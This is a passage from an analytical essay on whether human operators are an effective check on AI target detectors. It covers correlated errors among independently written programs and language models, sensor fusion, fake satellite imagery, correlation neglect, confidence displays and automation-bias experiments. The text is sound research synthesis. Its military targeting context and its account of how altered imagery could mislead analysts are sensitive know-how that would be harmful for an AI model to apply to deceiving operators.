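Engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical software safer by having several teams each write a version of the same program and taking the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing them. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200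 tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. The shared failures involved programmers from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common mistakes.

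In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

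Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419 times, so a vote could override a fault found in only one program, though not a fault that two of the three shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by 12 language models for 224 programming problems. Voting among the programs produced 43% to 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. No combination beat the best single model. The programs' failures also coincided more strongly on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed. If detectors behave the same way, adding another algorithm will help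 least with unusual targets, where an operator most wants a second opinion.

Better models may not make a second source more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. So if a force buys a better detector and a better program to check it, the few mistakes that remain may be ones that both make.

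A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

These experiments concern code and exam questions. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) is closer to targeting because it tests models that find and report objects in pictures. When a model pointed to objects in an image and then tried again, it repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. Results were mixed when a model reviewed its own draft, and on one task it confirmed its false reports nearly as often as its true ones. Checking with a different model gave a better warning of errors. A force that wants a software check should therefore use another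 developer's model instead of running its own again, though both models will still be searching the same picture.

### A person looking at the same picture

The mistakes of people and vision models only partly overlap. *LAION-C* (2025) measures this overlap with a score called error consistency. The score is 0 if two observers get the same images right and wrong only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they get exactly the same images right and wrong. Between people and models it ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. An analyst who looks at the same image as the machine is therefore a partly independent check on the machine's label.

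How independent a human check is probably depends on the model being checked. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that convolutional networks, an older design, rarely chose the same wrong labels as people, while models that combine vision with language did so much more often under some kinds of distortion. If newer detectors make more human-like mistakes, people will be a weaker check on them.

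The tests also used images that researchers had chosen, whereas a targeting operator sees images that software has selected. An FBI mistake after the 2004 Madrid train bombings illustrates the difference. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent pictures of it to the FBI. According to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, the FBI's computer returned a list of 20 people with similar prints. An examiner matched the print to one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, and two others confirmed the match. The FBI arrested Mayfield, but Spanish police then identified the print as an Algerian man's.

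The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General listed the unusual similarity of the two prints first among the causes of the error. The database search made such a similarity more likely. The website Forensic Resources notes in its summary of the inspector general's review that a search of an enormous database can find a confusingly similar print. The computer looks for the closest resemblances, so its wrong candidates are the ones most likely to fool a person too. Similarly, a detector that searches thousands of trucks for launchers also flags the trucks that look most like launchers. An analyst who rarely confuses the two on an ordinary road may do so much more often among the flagged vehicles.

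Knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion had also "tainted" the two later examinations, according to an international panel whose findings DOJ OIG reported. The panel recommended *blind verification*, in which the person checking a match does not know what anyone else decided. DOJ OIG also supported including non-matching decoy pairs so that checkers do not assume every pair is a match.

Blind verification keeps an earlier verdict from influencing the verifier, but the verifier can still be misled by a resemblance between the prints. The first examiner told DOJ OIG that when he made the match he knew only an identification number and which finger the print came from, and he still got it wrong. An operator who opens a picture with a yellow box and the word "launcher" already on it can be misled by both the label and the object's appearance. Hiding the label until the operator has given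 an opinion would reduce the label's influence, but the operator could still mistake a crane truck for a launcher if the two look alike.

### Two kinds of sensor

Nuclear forces guard against shared errors by using sensors that detect different physical effects. The US military requires two different sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before it retaliates. Richter and Tom explain this rule, known as *dual phenomenology*, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. The military relies mainly on infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's engines, and on radar, which picks up echoes from the missile.

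The best-known case for such a rule is a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983. Early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, and the system rated the warning's reliability as "highest". The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars then detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines, and sunlight produces no radar echo.

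Petrov had to judge the alarm before the radars could have detected any missiles. He relied on his beliefs about how a war would probably begin, and the radars, which were an independent source, confirmed his decision only afterwards. The alarm is therefore good evidence against trusting a confident output, but it also shows that information from an independent source may arrive too late.

In 1995, radar raised the alarm when Russian operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible American missile. Satellites reassured Russia's leaders that the United States had not launched its land-based missiles, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Neither kind of sensor was reliable in both incidents, so the protection came from having two kinds that could fail for different reasons.

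Software can weaken this protection by merging the sensors' data into a single verdict. Merging the data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and lets the system keep working if one fails, but the operator may no longer be able to tell whether both sensors detected a missile or one detected it very strongly. Richter and Tom see this danger in Chinese research on missile warning, although they acknowledge that outsiders can't be confident about what China requires before a launch. They suggest that a separate assessment for each kind of sensor would be a sign that the safeguard is still in place.

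The same could happen with the launcher behind the warehouses. A fused score of 95% might come from an image, a radio intercept and a heat reading that all indicate a launcher, or from one sharp image and two sources that add no information. Supporters of the outputs position can easily answer this, because the software could report a separate result for each source.

Confirmation takes time, and the US military does not always wait for it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction on missile warning. The instruction requires unambiguous warning of a strategic attack, but for shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in the field it puts speed first and accepts more false reports. This makes sense because a false warning in the field may only send soldiers to their shelters, while a false nuclear warning could start a war. A strike on a parked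 truck is like the nuclear case in that nobody can undo it, and there is usually more time for confirmation.

### When the raw evidence is fake

Opening the original picture does not help if someone altered it before either the machine or the operator received it. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone strike. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), the "before" image was a real Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain, and the "after" image was AI-generated. The post had more than 950,000 views.

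Iran had in fact attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. An analyst who recognised the base and looked for other reports of an attack would have found them, and might have accepted the picture as a result. The reports were independent evidence of an attack, but not of the damage shown in the picture.

Such fakes are now easy to make. On 30 July 2026, Google added a feature to Google Earth that generates an altered satellite view from a typed description. *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo that the researcher Matt Korda made with the feature, next to a real one. Google had said that anyone could check the images for a hidden watermark, but researchers quickly disproved this. The company suspended the feature the next day after journalists, human rights advocates and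 analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

Korda doubts that fake images alone would influence targeting. That seems right for pictures a force receives directly from its own satellites, because an enemy would have to break into the system to change them. The danger is greater when forces use open sources, as Maven does, or when an operator without access to classified imagery looks online for a second view. DW reports that many commercial satellite companies restricted public access to detailed images during the Iran war, so there were fewer genuine pictures for comparison.

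An operator who knows which satellite took a picture, and when, can look for another company's image of the same place. Someone who has altered the first picture would then have to alter the second as well. This is a better defence against altered images than examining the picture more closely, since few people know what a real satellite picture should look like.

### Counting the same evidence twice

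An operator who knew exactly how much two sources had in common could allow for the overlap and would lose nothing by looking at both. Operators rarely know this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, works out the loss that results from ignoring the overlap, which is called correlation neglect.

The framework, like Guo and colleagues' measure, values evidence by what an ideal decision-maker could gain from it. Someone has to estimate an unknown quantity, Y, and the value of a source, v, is the most that it could reduce the average penalty for error. If H is the person's own evidence and A is the machine's output, what the machine can add is

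v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The value a machine adds to a doctor's own evidence can be very different from its value alone. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1% if their errors are independent. If doctors treat only patients who probably have the disease, neither source is useful alone, but together they can justify treatment. By contrast, a machine that summarises an X-ray the doctor has already read may add almost nothing.

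People also make mistakes when they combine sources. Amin and colleagues prove that, for common measures of error, the actual benefit of advice equals v(A | H) minus a penalty for using it badly. When the penalty exceeds v(A | H), the person would have done better without the machine.

To measure overlap, they imagine a large pool of equally good clues about Y. The person and the machine each average some of these clues, and the *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. If a better machine gathers more clues from the same pool, λ stays about the same. For example, if an analyst studies images from the same satellites that a detector uses, making the detector more accurate would not increase the share of its evidence that is new to the analyst.

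The person in the model shows complete correlation neglect. They know how reliable each source is but combine the two as if they had no clues in common. Write τ_H and τ_A for the precision of the person's and the machine's evidence, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors, and τ_0 for the precision of what the person believed beforehand. The average squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

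The first term is the error if the sources really were separate, and the second is the cost of the overlap. Comparing this error with that of the person alone and the machine alone gives three thresholds:

- If λ is below 1/2, advice always improves on the person's own judgment. Above 1/2, it makes the person worse unless τ_A is greater than (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).
- The machine does better alone than with the person once τ_A exceeds [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ.
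- If λ is above 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H)), the person and machine together never beat the better of the two working alone.

The table applies these thresholds to a person whose prior belief is as precise as their own evidence. Each number is the ratio of the machine's clues to the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with machine does best | Machine alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
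| 25% | Never | Below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

The formula also means that giving an operator more access can make decisions worse. Suppose the prior belief, the operator's evidence and the machine's evidence each have a precision of 1, with no overlap. The average squared error is 0.333. If the operator then absorbs everything in the machine's imagery but still counts the machine's score as separate confirmation, the error rises to 0.375. If the operator instead got the same amount of new evidence from a source the machine had not used, the error would fall to 0.25.

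This is a serious problem for the view that access to the raw evidence is always a safeguard, but the model leaves out the main reason for opening an image, which is to check whether the machine misread it. The model's machine never misreads a clue, whereas a real detector may label a crane truck as a launcher. The model also concerns estimates of a quantity, while an operator has to approve or refuse a strike. Real people may neglect only part of the overlap. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in support of their assumption, including one in which AI predictions made some of the radiologists' diagnoses worse.

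Some of their proposed remedies favour the outputs position. Developers could train the machine to predict what people miss, and an interface could separate information that is new to the operator from what the operator already has. An operator who can see this distinction is less likely to count the same image twice.

But the model gives weaker support for keeping an operator who works only from outputs. If the operator's evidence overlaps at all with the machine's and the operator doesn't learn to allow for this, a machine that keeps improving will eventually do better alone. An operator whose evidence doesn't overlap with the machine's always improves the estimate, although by less as the machine gets better. When the prior belief and the operator's evidence both have a precision of 1, such an operator reduces the machine's error by a third if the machine's precision is also 1, and by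 about 8% if it is 10.

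## Do operators decide better when the machine shows its uncertainty?

The operator in that model knows exactly how precise each source is, but a real operator has to judge this from the screen. Supporters of the outputs position expect a good uncertainty output to make that possible. Researchers have tested this idea for more than twenty years, usually by giving one group a machine's advice and another group the same advice with the machine's confidence shown beside it.

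Displaying the machine's uncertainty could help people trust the machine more when it is reliable and less when it isn't. The display could also improve their final decisions and help them catch errors the machine makes with high confidence, which are especially dangerous in targeting because no confidence threshold will filter them out. Many studies measure only one of these benefits, but a display can provide one without the others.

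### The early studies

Much of the case for showing uncertainty goes back to an experiment with pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence in each case. The pilots who saw its current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the network's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

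This is still some of the best evidence for the outputs position, because the participants were professionals and the measure was whether the aircraft stalled. But the network was unusual in that its low-confidence advice was usually wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that the network was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when its confidence was low. Some pilots reported that they rejected all the low-confidence advice. That strategy would work much less well with a target detector. A detection scored at 60% is still more likely to be right than wrong, if the score is calibrated, so an operator who rejected every such detection would make more mistakes than one who accepted them all.

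Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, studied a task closer to targeting. Participants identified contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly. Some saw icons blurred or blended to show how uncertain each identity was, some saw these icons with probabilities, and some saw clear icons with probabilities. Those who saw only the blurred icons did as well as the others, and better on some measures. All three displays showed uncertainty, so the experiment didn't test whether showing it helps, although Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, later cited the result as an improvement from using blurred or blended icons.

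A follow-up suggests that format matters less than content. In *Displaying uncertainty*, Bisantz and colleagues (2005) found few differences between formats, but people did better when the display was more specific about the uncertainty.

### Matching trust to reliability

People respond to a machine's stated confidence. In the main experiment of *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. In each mission, a program recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to agree or choose the other. The program was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, a label described each recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the training explained that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. These students accepted highly confident advice more often and decided faster when they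 saw it, but they rejected more of the somewhat confident advice and took longer to decide on it.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) also found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that showing confidence helped people adjust their trust to the model. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that this was not enough to improve the decisions people and the model made together. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on whether people's trust was well placed.

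Telling operators about a machine's general tendencies can also help. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a simulated search for underwater mines in which a target-recognition program's false-alarm rate changed partway through. People who knew about the change trusted the program more, and their own readiness to report a mine stayed about the same. The readiness of people who didn't know seemed to shift with the program's false-alarm rate. But higher trust isn't always warranted, because when the program gave many false alarms, people were worse at telling mines from harmless objects than when they worked without it.

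The evidence is weaker on whether people notice how accurate the confidence figures are. Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 online participants who saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 decided whether to approve loans, first from the borrower's details and then again after seeing a predicted chance of repayment. Each person handled 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

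Correcting the model's scores reduced its average calibration error from 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from 6 to less than 1 for loans. The correction didn't change people's trust or how closely their decisions followed the predictions. This is not very surprising, because a 9-point gap amounts to about two outcomes in 20 cases, which hardly anyone would notice. The experiment doesn't show that people would ignore a much larger error, such as the 44-point gap that Lehmann and colleagues measured under heavy cloud.

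A further change did make people follow the predictions more closely. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. A common formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, which gives a stated 90% the weight of about 79% and a stated 10% the weight of about 17%. They exaggerated the calibrated numbers to cancel this effect, and in both experiments people's decisions then followed the predictions more closely than with calibration alone.

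This remedy would be risky in targeting. Nizri and colleagues measured agreement with the model, and people who agree with a model more often will also follow more of its mistakes. The display would also show a commander a number that its designers knew was too high. Anyone who took it literally, such as a lawyer reviewing the strike afterwards, would think the evidence had been stronger than it was.

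People may also learn poorly from a calibrated display. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a November 2026 paper, 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised first with the correct answers and then with a neural network that was right 94% of the time, before taking a test without the network. During practice with the network, one group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers.

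On the final test, only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated than at the start. The average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The experiment tested what people had learned, so it is no reason to show miscalibrated scores to someone deciding on a strike. But if a force wants analysts who can judge imagery for themselves, it may need a different display for training than for operations.

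### Making better final decisions

Showing the machine's uncertainty improves operators' final decisions only under some conditions. The most important seems to be that the machine's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration doesn't ensure this, as the earlier example of a program that scores every vehicle at 50% shows.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. They also worked out how accurate an ideal user could be with a given machine. If c is the person's own accuracy, m the machine's, and d the distance between the machine's typical confidence on right and wrong answers, the ideal user's accuracy is

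c × [m Φ(r) + (1 − m) Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(c) − logit(m)] / d − d/2. Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The first part of the formula covers cases in which the machine's confidence is too low and the person keeps their own answer. The second covers the machine's right answers that come with enough confidence for the person to accept. The separation score is Φ(d / √2).

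In a test of the prediction, 110 online participants watched animations of coloured dots for three seconds and chose the most common colour. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. Each person did this 100 times and learned the correct answer every time. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for someone who would be right 55% of the time without the AI and is equally confident in every case.

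| Machine's accuracy | Separation score | People alone | People with the machine | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Real people came close to the ideal, and slightly exceeded it in two rows, probably because they were surer of some of their own answers than of others. In the bottom row, a machine that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than machines that were right 66% of the time but had separation scores of 0.89 or less. A force that buys the most accurate detector may therefore not get the one that helps its operators most.

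This is good evidence for the outputs position, but the researchers chose the separation scores, and 0.99 is close to perfect. Developers can often correct a trained model's calibration, for example with temperature scaling, but Li and Steyvers note that improving separation usually requires changing the model or its training. Xu and colleagues tested a real language model, and its confidence was far less useful.

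Experiments with real image classifiers found smaller benefits. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 online participants named the plant or animal in each of 32 photographs. Everyone saw six possible labels in the order the network ranked them, and about half also saw a probability beside each label. Those who saw probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest, and were less overconfident. But participants would have been right 59% of the time if they had always accepted the network's first label.

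Showing a machine's confidence can also do harm. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 online participants to classify images distorted with noise. Each person answered, saw advice from one of three networks, and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the network's top-ranked label, while others saw its confidence in all 16 possible labels as shades of green.

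The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate network, made no significant difference with the middle one, and lowered the odds by 23% with the least accurate. A person who would be right 70% of the time without the display would be right about 73% of the time with it if they used the most accurate network, and about 64% if they used the least accurate.

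The three networks had the same design, but the best one had trained extensively on noisy images and the worst had never trained on them. The worst network also had the largest calibration error. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its misleading confidence caused the harm, although they can't separate this from its low accuracy. People who saw its confidence were more likely to change their own answers, which were better than the network's on average. Similarly, when smoke or cloud makes a headquarters' imagery unlike anything in a detector's training data, an operator who sees a confident score could do worse than one who sees only the label.

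In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students who saw confidence labels were overall no better than the others at telling good advice from bad, and their decision times and workload were about the same. They clearly used the labels, rejecting more of the wrong advice when confidence was low, but they also rejected more of the right advice, which cancelled the gain.

The labels may have added so little because someone with no evidence of their own should accept the advice whether it is 60% or 90% likely to be right. The label matters only to a person who has checked the options. That person should overrule the 60% advice if their own evidence favours the other vehicle by more than 1.5 to 1, and the 90% advice only if it does so by more than 9 to 1. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results, which Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues summarise as showing that accuracy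 improves only if the user knows enough to make up for the model's weaknesses.

Showing uncertainty as numbers or as colours can change particular decisions, but neither is clearly better. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 participants match customers' emails to standard replies that an AI had ranked. One group saw decimal scores and the other saw traffic lights. On one email, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, which appeared as yellow and red lights. In the numbers group, 96% chose the correct reply, compared with 84% in the lights group. On another email, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. In the numbers group, 66% chose correctly, compared with 88% in the lights group.

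In the second case, the AI had ranked the wrong reply first. The two yellow lights didn't single out one reply, so people had to choose for themselves, and most chose well. The numbers conveyed more information but made the wrong reply look like the best one. This explanation comes from a single email, and Markus and colleagues didn't vary the difficulty of the emails independently of the scores. All participants also saw some form of uncertainty, so the study can't show that either format is better than none.

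### Catching confident errors

None of these experiments shows that a confidence display helps people catch errors that the machine makes with high confidence, and some evidence suggests that the display makes these errors harder to catch. In the vehicle experiment, the two confidence labels appeared about equally often, so about ten of the program's 50 wrong recommendations in 200 missions were labeled "highly confident" and about 40 "somewhat confident". The students rejected a smaller share of the wrong recommendations labeled "highly confident" than of those labeled "somewhat confident".

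If advice is right 90% of the time, operators can reasonably demand strong evidence before overruling it, but they will then miss more of its errors. Calibration doesn't help with this, because it can't show which of the labels scored at 90% are wrong. A commander could require a score of 99% before striking, but that would reduce the number of targets as well as the number of errors.

A supporter of the outputs position might answer that the machine should also explain its advice. The vehicle experiment also tested this. In half the missions, the students saw a table and graphs showing how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. If the program had left out a condition, the symbol for it was missing from the graph, so a careful student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

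With the fuller display, the students made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and were better at telling good advice from bad. But the improvement came from accepting more of the right recommendations, and they rejected no more of the wrong ones. The explanations also did nothing to offset the effect of the "highly confident" label. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites several earlier experiments in which more explanation also made people more inclined to agree with a machine.

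The pilots in the icing experiment may have caught some confident errors, since those who saw changing confidence levels more often reversed a response that wasn't working. But they could tell from the aircraft's behavior, independently of the network, that the response wasn't working. They also had time to correct it, whereas an operator who learns from the aftermath of a strike that the label was wrong can't undo the strike.

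A machine with better separation would make fewer confident errors, which is probably the best hope for the view that better outputs can replace operators' independent access. With a separation score of 0.99, almost every wrong answer has lower confidence than almost every right one. But researchers can measure separation only on cases where they know the truth, so the score may not hold for a new kind of decoy.

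### From students to trained crews

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, but one study tested soldiers on a decision to use lethal force. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) recruited 36 active-duty American soldiers and analysed the results of 29. In virtual reality, each participant watched a soldier walk towards them down a street. The soldier's camouflage blended a friendly and an enemy pattern, and participants used it to decide which side he was on. They also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

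In every trial, a simulated recognition system drew a box around an approaching soldier. In some trials it also showed how likely he was to be an enemy, as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate updated ten times a second and became more accurate as he came closer.

Gardony and colleagues expected the uncertainty displays to improve accuracy but found little evidence that they changed the overall error rate. Participants were wrong about 27% of the time when the pattern was unmixed and 48% when it was an almost even blend. The displays did change which mistakes they made. When participants saw only the box, they were cautious about calling a clearly marked soldier an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training against friendly fire. This caution disappeared when the soldier started 75 metres away and participants could also see the bar or dots.

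For these distant soldiers, 18% of "enemy" decisions were wrong with the box alone and 33% with the dots. For "friendly" decisions, the figures were 38% and 37%. Only 29 people took part, so the estimates are imprecise, but the increase in wrong "enemy" decisions is worrying because each one means shooting at a friend. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the display more when they can't see well. That may be reasonable, but the display was also least accurate at a distance. Participants took 3.3 seconds on average to decide, so many probably answered before its accuracy had improved much.

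Such studies are hard to run with specialists. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, tested how military operators, when alert and when tired, worked with a program that pointed out possible threats. The operators were available only during a limited training period, so the researchers couldn't also test them tired and without the program, and had to use an earlier study for that comparison.

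The table shows how the main experiments differ from targeting in ways that go beyond who took part.

| Experiment | Participants | What they could see besides the machine's output | How they learned whether they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 instructor pilots | The aircraft's behaviour | From the aircraft |
| Gardony and colleagues | 29 soldiers | The approaching soldier | From a running score |
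| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 students | The map and vehicle data | After every mission |
| Li and Steyvers | 110 online participants | The coloured dots | After every animation |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | 135 online participants | The distorted image | After every image |
| Nizri and colleagues, loans | 175 online participants | The borrower's details | After every loan |
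| Nizri and colleagues, rain | 150 online participants | Nothing | After every forecast |

The laboratory results probably overstate how much uncertainty displays help, because participants got feedback. With it, they could learn within an hour or two how reliable the machine was at a given level of confidence. Targeting crews often get no such feedback.

Other differences could favour trained crews. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues found that people who knew more about the subject lowered their confidence appropriately when they saw the network's probabilities. An imagery analyst knows far more about launchers than most online participants know about plants. Crews are also busier than students with a single task. Some earlier experiments found that alarms with several levels of urgency worked better than on-off alarms, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests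 this was because the participants had other work to do and less time to check.

Expertise helps only if operators have something to apply it to. Nearly everyone in these experiments could look at the dots, the image or the approaching soldier, and the benefit came largely from knowing when to rely on their own view instead of the machine's. The participants in the rain experiment were the exception, since they had only the machine's number. In Li and Steyvers' formula, if a person's own answers are worthless, the result is the machine's accuracy, however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A commander who approves a database record and knows nothing else about the target is close to that position, so the experiments give little reason to expect the commander to decide better than a simple threshold would.

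## Do operators use other evidence when they have it?

The commander with only a database record could make a better decision with evidence from another source, but only by opening it, understanding it and taking it into account. For more than thirty years, psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly with students in simulators. They usually give participants a machine's advice alongside other evidence, make the advice wrong a few times, and count how many notice.

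### A faulty aid beside perfect gauges

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known of these experiments. Skitka gives the fullest account in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

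Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers told everyone that the gauges were 100% reliable, and warned the students who had the aid that it could be wrong.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

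Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this. The students estimated the accuracy of its instructions at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. They also had good reason to use the aid, since it raised the average number of correct responses from 84 to 89.

Skitka then tried some obvious remedies on 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no detectable difference. Neither did telling people in training that they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the errors people tend to make with such aids cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, although people still missed as many unannounced events. The verification results are discouraging for rules that simply order commanders to verify a target, like the bill now before the House. But the students had about ten seconds to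 notice a gauge, while a commander planning a strike on a warehouse may have hours and a staff to help.

The students in the simulator might have seen the gauges and disregarded them, or they might never have looked. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reports a fire in an aircraft's first engine while the gauges show that the second is failing. The scenario stated how reliable each source was. Most students chose the more reliable source, and they showed no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. This suggests that the simulator students mostly hadn't looked. But the scenario was also a much easier task, because the students were given both pieces of evidence together and didn't have to find them.

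### Looking without noticing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which evidence people opened. They trained 56 engineering students to run a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, 42 students saw a computer's diagnosis, and the other 14 had to work out the fault alone. Everyone could click on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and two to four of these readings were enough to identify most faults.

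After diagnosing 18 faults in a row correctly, the computer got the next one wrong, and 18 of the 42 students accepted its diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without the computer, 13 identified the same fault correctly from the same readings, so the readings were clear enough for a trained person. Some of the gap may come from practice, because the students without the computer had been diagnosing faults themselves for longer. The rest probably comes from seeing the computer's answer first.

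Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to prove the computer wrong. They spent no longer than usual on each reading, while the students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers didn't fit.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them, but four could not correctly report what they showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

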